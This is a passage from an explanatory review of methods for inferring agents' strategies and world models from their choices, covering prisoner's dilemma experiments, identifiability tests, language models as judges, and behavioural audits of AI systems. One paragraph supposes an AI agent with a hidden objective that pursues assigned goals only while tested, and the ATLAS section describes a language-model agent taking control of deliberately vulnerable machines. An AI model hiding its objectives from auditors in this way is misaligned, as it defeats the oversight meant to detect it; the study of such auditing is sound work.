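In the ultimatum game, I is partly a belief, because it depends on what the responder expects other people to do later. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can often explain the same behavior. A person who turns left at a fork might want to find a treasure and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid it and believe it is on the right. An analyst who already knows the goal can infer the belief from the turn.

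Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used this in *General agents contain world models* to recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. A goal can have several steps in sequence, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change over time. The agent must be able to observe every state and reach it from any other, and its policy must be deterministic.

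In this method, the analyst gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The analyst asks the agent to press the button 100 times and get either at most k openings or more than k, and to commit to one with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier result. It chooses "more than k" when k is small, "at most k" when k is large, and switches near k = 70, so the analyst can infer that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but it can't be far off, because the wrong choice would then almost always fail.

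If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the analyst's estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ = 0.1, the estimate for the door is within 0.068 of the truth when n = 101 and within 0.022 when n = 1,001. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the analyst might conclude that the event never happens. If an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, its policy places no useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect at such goals.

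Competence at every goal is a demanding condition, but the method can still work when agents fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that randomize and to partly observable environments, although the model recovered from a randomized agent is less accurate.

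The recovered model describes the environment, not necessarily the agent's beliefs. A competent agent's choices have to match the real probabilities, so an analyst can infer those probabilities from the choices even if the agent doesn't represent them in any recognizable form or use them to plan. Richens and colleagues show that the same method can recover something like the agent's own beliefs if the analyst instead assumes that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model of the world. Under that assumption, an agent that wrongly believed the door opened half the time would switch near k = 50. But this requires the agent to have such a model and act consistently on it, which its behavior can't fully establish.

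The method also doesn't reveal what the agent itself wants, because the analyst supplies the goal each time. An agent that can open the door on request can also keep it shut on request, and we can't tell from these abilities which it would choose if nobody asked. An agent with a hidden objective could meet every condition of the theorem by pursuing whatever goals it was given during the test.

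## How well do methods recover strategies that are known?

Economists have inferred very different strategies from the same choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011. For one treatment (one combination of payoffs and expected game length), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 percent of the players used Tit for Tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90 percent used Semi-Grim, which randomizes after a one-sided defection. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this example to show how much the estimates depend on which strategies the analyst considers.

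Nobody recorded what those players meant to do, so the data can't show who was right. But researchers can test the methods on players whose strategies are known, either because the players wrote them down or a program generated the moves.

### Strategy frequency estimation

Both estimates come from finite mixture models. The version economists use most is strategy frequency estimation. The analyst lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player uses one of them in every match, apart from random errors ("trembles") that occur with probability ε. The analyst then finds the share of players using each strategy and the tremble rate that together make all the records most probable. A candidate can also have a free parameter, such as Semi-Grim's probability q, which the analyst estimates at the same time.

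The tremble rate ε determines how strongly a few moves favor one strategy over another. Suppose a player's choices differ from Tit for Tat in two rounds and from Grim Trigger in four. If ε is 5 percent, each extra mismatch makes the record 0.95/0.05 = 19 times less probable, so the record is 19² = 361 times as probable under Tit for Tat as under Grim Trigger. If ε is 20 percent, the factor is only 4² = 16.

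The standard method gives everyone the same tremble rate, so it can overstate certainty about careless players and understate it about careful ones. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) lets the rate differ between people. It compares 60 specifications that seemed plausible in advance and selects one with six strategies, each with its own distribution of tremble rates. This suggests that users of some strategies are more consistent than users of others, but it doesn't show that the six strategies are the right ones.

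### Plans that take over the game

In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (*American Economic Review*, 2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the method by asking participants for their strategies. Participants first played normally for about 20 minutes. They then specified a plan by answering five questions about what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For another 20 minutes they made every choice themselves, and between matches they saw what their plan would have done and could revise it. The software then played about 15 more matches using each person's final plan. Participants earned money for every point throughout, so a careless plan would have cost them money.

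The main experiment had 246 participants in five treatments. Mutual defection always paid 25 points, and a lone defector got 50 while the other player got 12. Mutual cooperation paid either 32 or 48, and the probability of another round was 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10.

The next table compares the percentage of players who planned to use each strategy with the percentage the method estimated from their choices. It covers only players whose plans were among the strategies compared. Each cell gives the planned percentage first and the estimate second, and a dash marks a strategy that was not compared in that treatment. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player.

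| Chance of another round, payoff for cooperation | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 32 | – | – | 8 / 0 | 19 / 24 | 73 / 76 |
| 1/2, 48 | 4 / 6 | 22 / 13 | 42 / 48 | 4 / 6 | 29 / 27 |
| 3/4, 32 | 2 / 0 | 12 / 13 | 13 / 10 | 13 / 28 | 59 / 48 |
| 3/4, 48 | 9 / 17 | 36 / 13 | 41 / 56 | – | 14 / 15 |
| 9/10, 32 | 2 / 9 | 50 / 50 | 22 / 11 | 7 / 7 | 18 / 23 |

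Most of the estimates are reasonably close. The worst error is in the fourth row, where 36 percent of the plans were Tit for Tat but the method found only 13 percent. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger together make up 86 percent of both the plans and the estimate, so the method recovered how many people used a cooperative strategy but divided them wrongly among the three. These strategies make the same moves until someone defects, and people in this treatment cooperated in 77 percent of rounds while they were writing plans.

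Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran simulations. In the simplest, one simulated player with a tremble rate of 10 percent faced an opponent who cooperated or defected at random. The estimates approached the true shares as the number of matches grew. The estimates were also close to the true shares in simulated experiments of the same size as the real ones. But every simulated player used a strategy from the list, so these simulations don't show what happens when the list is incomplete.

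### Missing and unnecessary candidates

Another comparison shows the effect of leaving out a strategy that people use. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated all players' strategies using the list of strategies from their 2011 study, which doesn't include Suspicious Tit for Tat. In the treatment with the shortest matches and the lower payoff for cooperation, 53 percent of plans were Always Defect and 14 percent were Suspicious Tit for Tat, but the estimated share of players using Always Defect was 96 percent.

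If a strategy is missing from the candidate set, the method assigns its players to whichever candidate needs the fewest trembles to explain their moves. For example, suppose a Suspicious Tit for Tat player plays ten matches. The partners always defect, except that one of them cooperates in the first round, and the player copies that move in the next round. Always Defect needs one tremble to explain this record, while Tit for Tat needs ten, one at the start of each match. With a tremble rate of 5 percent, the record is about 300 billion (19⁹) times as probable under Always Defect.

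Part of the excess in the real data isn't a mistake, because about one in eight plans in this treatment was written differently from Always Defect but produced the same behavior when followed without errors. Most of these plans prescribed defection in the first round and cooperation only after mutual cooperation. Someone who follows such a plan without errors never reaches mutual cooperation, and so always defects.

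Including strategies that nobody uses does much less harm. The 2011 list contains Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round, and a strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds and then forgives. Each accounted for at most 3 percent of plans in any treatment, and the method never estimated either share at more than 2 percent. A candidate gains a share only if it explains some records better than the others do, and an unused strategy rarely does. This holds for a fixed strategy that the data can distinguish from the ones in use, but a candidate with a free parameter can be fitted to the records of people who use other strategies.

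### Finding Semi-Grim where nobody used it

Romero and Rosokha let people write strategies that randomize. Of 158 participants, 124 passed a quiz on the instructions and went on to play 60 matches. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.95. Participants wrote rules by using a slider to set their probability of cooperating after a given outcome, from 0 to 100 percent. With five probabilities to choose, they could build 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, different strategies. They played ten matches normally and ten with rules that they could override. The software then played their rules for 20 matches, let them edit the rules, and played the edited rules for another 20.

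In the final version, 83 of the 124 strategies were random in at least one situation that could arise. Another 39 were deterministic, and 37 of those were Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger or Always Defect. The other two randomized only after histories they could never reach. Nobody had built Semi-Grim, and only ten strategies qualified even when Romero and Rosokha allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points from its pattern. The largest group of clearly random strategies treated the two kinds of one-sided defection differently. A typical member was a noisy version of Tit for Tat that cooperated with probability 0.6 after defecting against a cooperator and 0.25 after cooperating against a defector.

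Romero and Rosokha then estimated the strategies from the choices in the last 20 matches, as if they had never seen the rules. They first used the 20 deterministic candidates that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had proposed. Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and Always Defect came out most common, which is roughly right, although the Tit for Tat share seems to include people who used the noisy version. Then they used Breitmoser's six candidates, several of which have free parameters. Semi-Grim came out first, with 35 percent.

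The next table shows why Semi-Grim fits so many people's choices. For each outcome, written with the player's own action first, the table gives the approximate share of rounds that followed it and each strategy's response.

| Last round | Share of rounds | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Always Defect | Semi-Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 30% | c | c | d | c |
| dd | 50% | d | d | d | d |
| cd | 10% | d | d | d | c with probability q |
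| dc | 10% | c | d | d | c with probability q |

Semi-Grim prescribes the same moves as Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger in the 80 percent of rounds that follow mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Only the other 20 percent can make it fit worse than they do, and its free parameter q reduces the mismatch in those rounds. Breitmoser's candidates also leave out the first round, so Semi-Grim can describe people whether they open with cooperation or defection. When Romero and Rosokha assigned each player to the most probable candidate, the Semi-Grim group included people whose rules were close to Grim Trigger, Tit for Tat and even Always Defect.

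The model estimates one parameter value for everyone it assigns to a candidate, so the strategy that a candidate represents can change with the people assigned to it. One of the six candidates was a generalized Grim Trigger, which always cooperates after mutual cooperation and has a single, usually low, probability of cooperating after anything else. With all six candidates included, the estimate of that probability was 24 percent, and the people assigned to the type mostly used the noisy Tit for Tat. This probably left many true Grim Trigger players closer to Semi-Grim. Without one of the other candidates, the estimate fell to 2.5 percent, and the people assigned to the type really played Grim Trigger or Always Defect. Only two players were assigned to the type in both analyses, but an analyst who saw only its name and its share of players could easily have thought that both described the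 same people.

Romero and Rosokha warn that lists of randomizing strategies can fit the data well and still misrepresent what people do.

The result casts doubt on the estimate of 90 percent Semi-Grim in the 2011 data but doesn't refute it, because the 2011 matches were much shorter on average and the players chose their moves one at a time without writing rules.

### Are the written rules the true strategies?

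In the last 20 matches of Romero and Rosokha's experiment, software made every choice by following the rules, so those rules can serve as the true strategies when testing an estimator. Dal Bó and Fréchette's comparison is harder to interpret because people were still choosing for themselves. A gap between their plans and the estimates could mean that the method failed or that people departed from their plans.

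The rules are weaker evidence of how people play when nobody asks for rules. After a round in which only the partner had defected, players in Romero and Rosokha's experiment cooperated 35 percent of the time in the first ten matches and 12 percent in the last 20. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because a rule affects earnings in many rounds while a single choice affects one, because writing a rule makes people think about situations in advance, and because people were still learning. Between the two automatic stages, 67 of the 84 players with some randomness in their rules changed their strategy, compared with 8 of the 38 without any. Twice as many changes reduced randomness as increased it.

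The interface may also have caused some of the randomness. On the slider, 99 of the 101 positions produced a random rule. Since rules could depend only on the last round, someone who wanted to forgive one defection but punish two in a row might have settled for forgiving half the time. In follow-up sessions, players first chose between a deterministic and a random rule, and could write rules that depended on up to the last eight rounds. Most strategies still contained some randomness, but players replaced some of the random one-round rules with deterministic rules that depended on earlier rounds as well.

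Dal Bó and Fréchette found less evidence that their interface distorted strategies. They compared choices with those in their 2011 experiment, which didn't ask for plans, and found few significant differences. They also ran sessions with a menu of longer-memory strategies, and others with more options, including rules that depend on past payoffs or change after a certain round. With a 9/10 chance of another round, about 85 percent of people in both versions still chose a plan that the original five questions could express.

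### Language models as judges of scripted players

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked language models to identify scripted rock-paper-scissors players from a list of 19 scripts. Sixteen scripts choose each move with fixed odds. The other three react to the opponent's last move by copying it, playing the move that beats it, or playing the move that loses to it. The models were given records of 100 to 1,000 rounds, with 150 games at each length. For four of the seven models, the paper reports the percentage of reactive players each detected.

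| Model | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 42 | 48 | 44 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82 | 88 | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58 | 52 | 34 | 40 |

All four models did worse with 1,000 rounds than with 100, even though longer records should make the task easier. Their errors were failures of inference, not identifiability, because the records contained enough evidence to identify every player. Wang and colleagues did so at every length by calculating the probability of each record under every script and picking the script with the highest. Such evidence builds up quickly. For example, a player who chooses moves with equal odds has a 1 in 19,683 chance of copying the opponent nine times in a row.

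The calculation's perfect score also depends on having the right script in the list and on opponents who vary their moves. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who copies the opponent's last move looks exactly like one who always plays rock, except perhaps in the first round.

With 100 rounds, presenting the record as a table raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 72 to 98 percent for players with fixed odds, but lowered it from 58 to 29 percent for reactive ones. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and the other models were also weaker than the best current models, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the best models would do. A model that can write and run code could also do the probability calculation itself.

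In another experiment, the models had to identify the players and then continue the game for 1,000 rounds. Matching how often a player chose each move was poor evidence that a model had found the player's rule. Wang and colleagues examined 282 cases in which a model had recovered the wrong strategy, and in 42 percent of them the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors were still within about two percentage points of the correct ones.

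Models that named the right rule couldn't always apply it. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by showing the models the true history and asking only for the next move. Even when it had identified the player correctly, DeepSeek Chat got the move right only 67 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner. When the rules depended on the last two rounds, DeepSeek Reasoner still identified most players but followed their rules less reliably over a long continuation.

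### From simulated players to language models

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma who used one of four known strategies: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Several classifiers did very well on error-free play. When 5 percent of moves were errors, the most accurate classifier, a long short-term memory network (a neural network that reads a sequence in order), labeled about 94 percent of the players correctly. The researchers then applied the best classifier to language models, whose strategies are unknown.

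The researchers then gave this network records of ten-round games between language models. They kept only the games in which the network assigned a probability above 90 percent to a single strategy for each player. This filter should remove many ambiguous records, such as ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

But the filter can't detect a strategy that is missing from the list. Suppose a language model plays Grim Trigger against a partner who always defects. It cooperates once and then defects nine times, exactly as Tit for Tat would. Always Defect would produce this record only with one tremble, and the other two strategies would need at least eight. If the four strategies are equally common and the tremble rate is 5 percent, the probability of Tit for Tat is 95 percent, so the record passes the filter with the wrong label. The classifier's 94 percent accuracy doesn't account for this kind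 of error because none of the simulated players used Grim Trigger.

The reported shares of strategies are also hard to interpret. Huynh and colleagues used rules to add to the network's labels every other listed strategy consistent with a game's record, so one game could count toward several strategies. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift made up 46.5 percent of the resulting labels for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest share of any strategy for any model. Yet the paper's conclusion says that the same model frequently defaulted to Always Defect. The researchers could have checked a simulated player's actual strategy to see which description was right, but they had no such record for Llama.

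## How can a recovered strategy be tested when the truth is unknown?

Researchers rarely have a script or written plan to compare with the strategy they recover. They can still check for errors, starting before they fit a model. The checks below catch different errors, and a strategy that passes them all may still be false.

### Counting before fitting

A model can't be identifiable if it has more free parameters than the data have free probabilities. Having enough probabilities doesn't guarantee identifiability, as Goodman's example of three types and four binary moves showed. To check for this problem numerically, the analyst picks parameter values at random, changes each one slightly, and counts the independent directions in which the predicted probabilities move. Goodman's model fails this check because it has fewer such directions than parameters. Allman and colleagues warn that several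 separate solutions may remain even when the two numbers match.

The analyst can also test how many types are needed to explain the data. Suppose each player makes four moves, and a table shows the probability of each sequence, with four rows for the possible first two moves and four columns for the possible last two. If moves are independent given the type, each type contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the table's rank can't exceed the number of types. The earlier population with cooperation rates of 0.8 and 0.2 gives rank 2. The population of 18 percent Always Cooperate, 18 percent Always Defect and 64 percent coin tossers gives rank 3, so the analyst knows before fitting any model that two types are too few.

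Sampling noise gives almost every real table full rank, so the analyst needs a statistical test to estimate the true rank. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) uses a sequence of tests, raising the hypothesized rank until the data no longer reject it. The result is only a lower bound on the number of types, because the rank can fall short of that number when the types' distributions are linearly dependent, as *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models* (2019) explains. Even this bound can fail if moves influence each other directly, because the rank can then be too high.

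Some identifiability conditions involve only known quantities. For example, the rank condition for recovering a reward from two environments uses discount factors and transition probabilities, so an analyst can check it before observing any choices. Sufficient variability is harder to check because it concerns the hidden factors.

### Simulating and refitting

In parameter recovery, the analyst simulates agents with known parameter values, fits the model to their behavior, and compares the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, did this with 1,000 simulated gamblers, who each made 1,000 choices between two slot machines. The gamblers learned the machines' values at a rate α and chose each machine with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q was its estimated value. Recovery was fairly good overall,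 but estimates of β were most accurate when its true value was between 1 and 10. Above that range, gamblers almost always pick the machine they rate higher, so raising β further barely changes their choices. Because recovery depends on the true parameter values, the simulations should cover the values that real agents seem to have.

Repeating the exercise with longer records helps diagnose poor estimates. If the estimates approach the true values, the original problem was too little data. If they don't, the parameters may be unidentifiable, or the fitting program may have a bug.

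Model recovery applies the same idea to whole strategies. The analyst simulates agents from every candidate, fits all the candidates to each agent, and records which one fits best in a table called a confusion matrix.

Suppose an analyst simulates 2,000 players of each of three strategies for seven rounds. Half of them meet a partner who always cooperates, and half meet one who defects only in round 4. Players make the wrong move 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes don't change what they plan to do next. If two strategies fit a record equally well, the analyst picks the one with fewer internal states, or tosses a coin if that is also a tie. These are the expected results:

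| True strategy | Labeled Always Cooperate | Labeled Tit for Tat | Labeled Grim Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1,891 | 90 | 19 |
| Tit for Tat | 1,099 | 810 | 91 |
| Grim Trigger | 1,019 | 90 | 891 |

Always Cooperate has the highest recovery rate, at 95 percent, but its label is the least reliable. Only 47 percent of the 4,009 players who receive it use the strategy. Only 45 percent of Grim Trigger players get the right label, but 89 percent of the Grim Trigger labels are correct.

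Wilson and Collins's inversion matrix gives the probability that each model generated the data, given which model fitted best. In their simulations, a model that chooses at random always fitted best when it had generated the data, but when it fitted best, the probability that it was the true model was only 54 percent. Their most complex model fitted best in 30 percent of the simulations it had generated, and when it fitted best, the probability that it was the true model was 97 percent. These probabilities assume that the candidate models are equally common to begin with.

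The confusion matrix can also reveal a poorly designed experiment. If every player in the example met the partner who defects, the recovery rates would be 89, 81 and 89 percent. If every player met only the partner who always cooperates, adding more players would not improve recovery.

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a perfect confusion matrix and correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between true and recovered parameters. The matrix shows that the method can tell the candidate models apart when one of them generated the data. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best case, because the process behind real behavior is probably more complex than any candidate.

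An analyst can make the test harder by simulating agents that the model does not describe. Wilson and Collins simulated gamblers who preferred one side and fitted a model that left out this preference. The estimates of α and β were much worse than when the model included it, even though the preference itself was of no interest.

### Comparing repeated fits

A fitting program searches from a starting guess and can get stuck on a poor solution. Wilson and Collins recommend running it from many random starting guesses and adding more until the best fit stops improving. If several starts end with equally good fits but different strategies, the data probably don't identify the strategy.

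The analyst has to align the solutions before comparing them. For types, this means trying every way of matching the labels and keeping the closest. For continuous factors, researchers often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Let z₁, …, zₙ be the factors from one run and z̃₁, …, z̃ₙ those from another, both calculated for the same records. Then

MCC = max over σ of (1/n) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, z̃_σ(i))|,

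where σ ranges over all one-to-one matchings of the factors. An MCC of 1 means that the runs found the same factors up to order, sign, scale and zero point. If one run found caution and forgiveness and the other found the same factors rotated by 45 degrees, the MCC would be 0.71.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, show that a high MCC can be misleading. They compared learned factors with true ones, but the same problems affect comparisons between runs. One problem is that correlation between the factors can raise the MCC. Suppose the second run finds "twice caution plus forgiveness" and "caution plus twice forgiveness". The MCC is 0.89 if caution and forgiveness are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the blend is the same.

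A high MCC can even arise by chance. Pure noise with half as many dimensions as samples scored 0.83, because the matching picks out the largest accidental correlations. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random representation for comparison. The MCC also ignores factors that have no partner, so in their tests a representation that kept only one of ten factors scored a perfect 1.

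Even real agreement between runs may come from a shared training setup rather than from the runs having found the true strategy. For example, a penalty on internal states would push every run toward the same simple rule. Locatello and colleagues' experiment showed that different seeds can produce very different representations, but similar representations would not have been proof that they were correct. Changing the architecture and the penalty is therefore more informative than changing only the seed.

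The analyst can also search for disagreement by fixing one quantity at a series of values and refitting everything else each time. If the fit is equally good with 0 percent and 40 percent Grim Trigger players, the share of Grim Trigger players is unknown, even if the original runs agreed on it.

### Choosing histories where the candidates disagree

To separate the surviving candidates, the analyst needs conditions in which they make different predictions, and should write the predictions down first.

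Suppose Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger all fit a player who has only experienced mutual cooperation. An experimenter could have the partner defect once and then cooperate four times. That would clearly distinguish Grim Trigger from the other two, but Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat would differ in only one reply, which might be a mistake. Adding a second defection would make them differ in two replies, which a single mistake could not explain. Each column below gives one move by the partner and the player's reply in the next round.

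| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | d | c | c | d | c |
| Always Cooperate replies | c | c | c | c | c |
| Tit for Tat replies | d | c | c | d | c |
| Grim Trigger replies | d | d | d | d | d |

Every pair of strategies now differs in at least two replies. With a 5 percent error rate, a player who makes no mistakes produces a record at least 361 times as probable under the right strategy as under either of the others.

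This test can refute any of the three strategies, but it can mislead if the player uses a fourth. A player who punishes each defection for two rounds and then forgives would reply d, d, c, d, d. The best match in the table is Grim Trigger with one mistake. That match wouldn't look suspicious, because about 20 percent of Grim Trigger players would make exactly one mistake in five replies. A longer run of cooperation by the partner would expose the difference.

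The same approach works for quantities other than strategies. In Bayesian models of perception, a person's judgment depends on what they expect to see and how bad they consider different errors. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, found that the two can be confounded when the second is unknown, but that responses at several noise levels distinguish them.

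The analyst should also have the fitted model generate its own choices, because a model can predict an agent's next choice well from the agent's real history and still fail to reproduce the agent's behavior. Wilson and Collins describe an example by Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner faced two options that sometimes swapped values. A model that repeats earlier choices predicted the learner's next choice better than win-stay, lose-shift did, because the learner often repeated itself. But the model ignored rewards, so it could not respond to a swap when it generated its own choices.

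### Reporting the near-ties

Several models may still fit about equally well after these checks. Reporting only the best one leaves out the most useful information, which is where the others disagree with it. For the player who has only experienced mutual cooperation, an analyst should report that the chance of cooperation after a defection could be anywhere from near 0 to near 1. Wilson and Collins also recommend reporting how many participants each model fits best, since different people may use different strategies.

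It is tempting to assume that models with nearly the same fit are nearly the same model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this can be false. They studied a class of models that includes many language models. Such a model turns an input x into a vector f(x), gives each possible output y a vector g(y), and sets

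p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)).

If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, their representations f(x) are equal up to an invertible linear transformation. But this guarantee can fail when the probabilities differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that arranged the same clusters of inputs in different orders. As they made the vectors g(y) longer, both models assigned nearly all the probability to the same output for each input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet their linear similarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, never exceeded 0.001. The remaining evidence of this difference was in the tiny probabilities of the unlikely outputs.

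Something similar happened without any special construction. Two image classifiers trained in the same way had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a similarity of only 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses.

Strategies that differ only after rare histories can likewise be hard to tell apart. If a partner defects once in a thousand rounds and players make mistakes 5 percent of the time, the average KL divergence between Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat is less than 0.003 per round, even though the two strategies prescribe opposite replies to every defection.

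In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that representations must be similar if the models' logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant for each input, are close enough. A small KL divergence ensures this only if no probability is too small. If every probability is at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL divergence.

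For τ = 0.001, the factor in brackets is about 190,000. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 19, which rules out very little. Average fit mostly reflects the likely actions, so an analyst who can read an agent's log-probabilities should also compare them for unlikely actions.

### When the remaining ambiguity is small

The opposite can also happen, with a model that is not exactly identifiable but leaves only a negligible range of answers. Cui and Xu prove this for a large class of questionnaire models in *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions*. Each respondent has hidden traits z and answers p yes-or-no questions. The probability of a yes to question j is

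f(βⱼ + αⱼᵀz),

where f is a known function such as the logistic curve, βⱼ sets how common a yes is, and αⱼ sets how strongly the answer depends on each trait. The distribution of traits in the population can have almost any shape.

Exact identifiability fails for almost all parameter values. The answers provide only 2ᵖ − 1 free probabilities, while the trait distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Any small enough change in the parameters can therefore be offset exactly by a change in the trait distribution. But Cui and Xu also prove that, up to rotation of the traits, equivalent parameters can differ by at most

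C exp(−c(log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants. This shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. In one simulation with a single trait and six questions, the parameters could be rescaled by only about one part in 10³⁴ without changing the distribution of answers. The ambiguity was larger with three traits.

The reassurance is weaker for the traits themselves. The bound on the ambiguity in their distribution shrinks only as 1/√p, so a bound ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many questions. The number of traits can be ambiguous too, because a different trait distribution can imitate the effect of an extra trait with weak influence.

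Agent data could fit this model if an evaluator gave many agents the same large set of separate scenarios, each in a fresh session. A repeated game does not fit because each move can affect the next, and the model requires answers to be independent given the traits. The function f must also be known, and every trait must affect enough of the answers. A thousand runs of one AI system with fixed traits would still provide only one draw from the trait distribution. Since rotation remains possible, the recovered traits could still mix caution and forgiveness. Cui and Xu say analysts need a way to calculate the ambiguity for a given number of questions, so for now the practical substitute is to simulate data and refit the model.

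### What ATLAS has recovered

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) infers finite-state models from the recorded actions of AI agents. Its case study used HackingBuddyGPT, a program that lets a language model try to gain full control of a Linux machine. The program ran with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, 20 times on each, with at most 20 turns per run.

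The same language model then sorted the commands and the machine's outputs into categories, such as "found something exploitable". An algorithm called Alergia arranged the resulting sequences in a tree and merged points that had similar continuations. For each machine, this produced a Markov chain whose states are pairs of action and output categories. In one machine's chain, the agent took control immediately in 30 percent of cases after learning that it could run any command as administrator, and explored further in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it delayed.

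They tested the chains' usefulness by turning them into hints for two weaker models, which each made 60 attempts per method. When the program followed the chain during the attack and suggested one step at a time, successes rose from 3 to 17 for the smaller model and from 1 to 23 for the larger one. This is good evidence that the method passes on useful knowledge about the machines, but weaker evidence about the chains, because the method also prevented repetition and detected dead ends. A control with those two features but a chain from the wrong machine would show how much the right chain contributes.

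A useful guide to breaking into a machine also may not be the agent's strategy. Each chain combines the agent's choices with the machine's responses, so changing the machine could change the chain even if the agent followed the same rule. To isolate the rule, researchers could model only the probability of each action given the machine's outputs, as Nicoletti and Celani did with their finite state controllers.

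The small amount of data is another concern. Twenty runs of 20 turns give at most 400 steps per machine, and one of the chains has 57 states, so it averages at most about seven steps per state. If the 30 percent figure came from six cases out of 20, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 54 percent.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no tests on agents with known rules, and they invite others to work on validation. Researchers could start by scripting several agents, such as one that always checks its administrator rights first and one that never repeats a failed command. Running these agents' records through the whole process, including the sorting into categories, would give a confusion matrix of scripted against recovered strategies. Researchers could also repeat the sorting with a different language model and learn new chains from fresh runs. They should then compare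 the chains' predictions, because the names and number of states could change without changing the predicted behavior.

The most informative test would be to edit what the agent sees. Suppose the chain predicts that the agent will try an administrator command after finding the right permission. Researchers could hide that permission in some runs, or offer a second way in, and check whether the agent's next actions change as predicted. They should also predict the same runs with a simpler model that uses only the last output. If the learned states predict the agent's choices better than the simpler model does across many such edits, including on machines outside the data ATLAS learned from, it would be reasonable to call them a model of the agent's strategy for this kind of task.

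## What can a behavioral audit of an AI system establish?

A behavioral audit assesses an AI system using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor can't see how the system works but has far more control over it than an experimenter has over a person. The auditor can restart the system to clear its memory of earlier tests, put it in the same situation a thousand times, and write the history it responds to, including moves the system never made.

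### What control over the agent adds

One ten-round match of the prisoner's dilemma reveals only ten of a deterministic strategy's 1,023 decisions. An auditor who can restart the program can reveal every decision by playing it against all 512 possible sequences of nine partner moves. If the program randomizes, the auditor also has to vary the program's own past moves, for a total of 349,525 possible histories. Sampling each history 100 times would take about 35 million calls, which is expensive but possible.

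The auditor can also rewrite the history to run the override test that separates Ann, who switches strategies, from Ben, who repeats his last move. But the edit might not affect a system that keeps private notes.

By running copies of a program's saved state, an auditor can tell whether it drew one of four types before the game or is the single player described earlier, who imitates a population of those types. No choice of the partner's moves can distinguish the two. The imitator cooperates with probability 0.25 after the partner's first defection. Suppose the auditor saves the program's state at that point, without reading it, and runs 1,000 copies with fresh random numbers. Every copy gives the same reply if the program drew a type before the game, whereas about 250 copies cooperate if it is the imitator.

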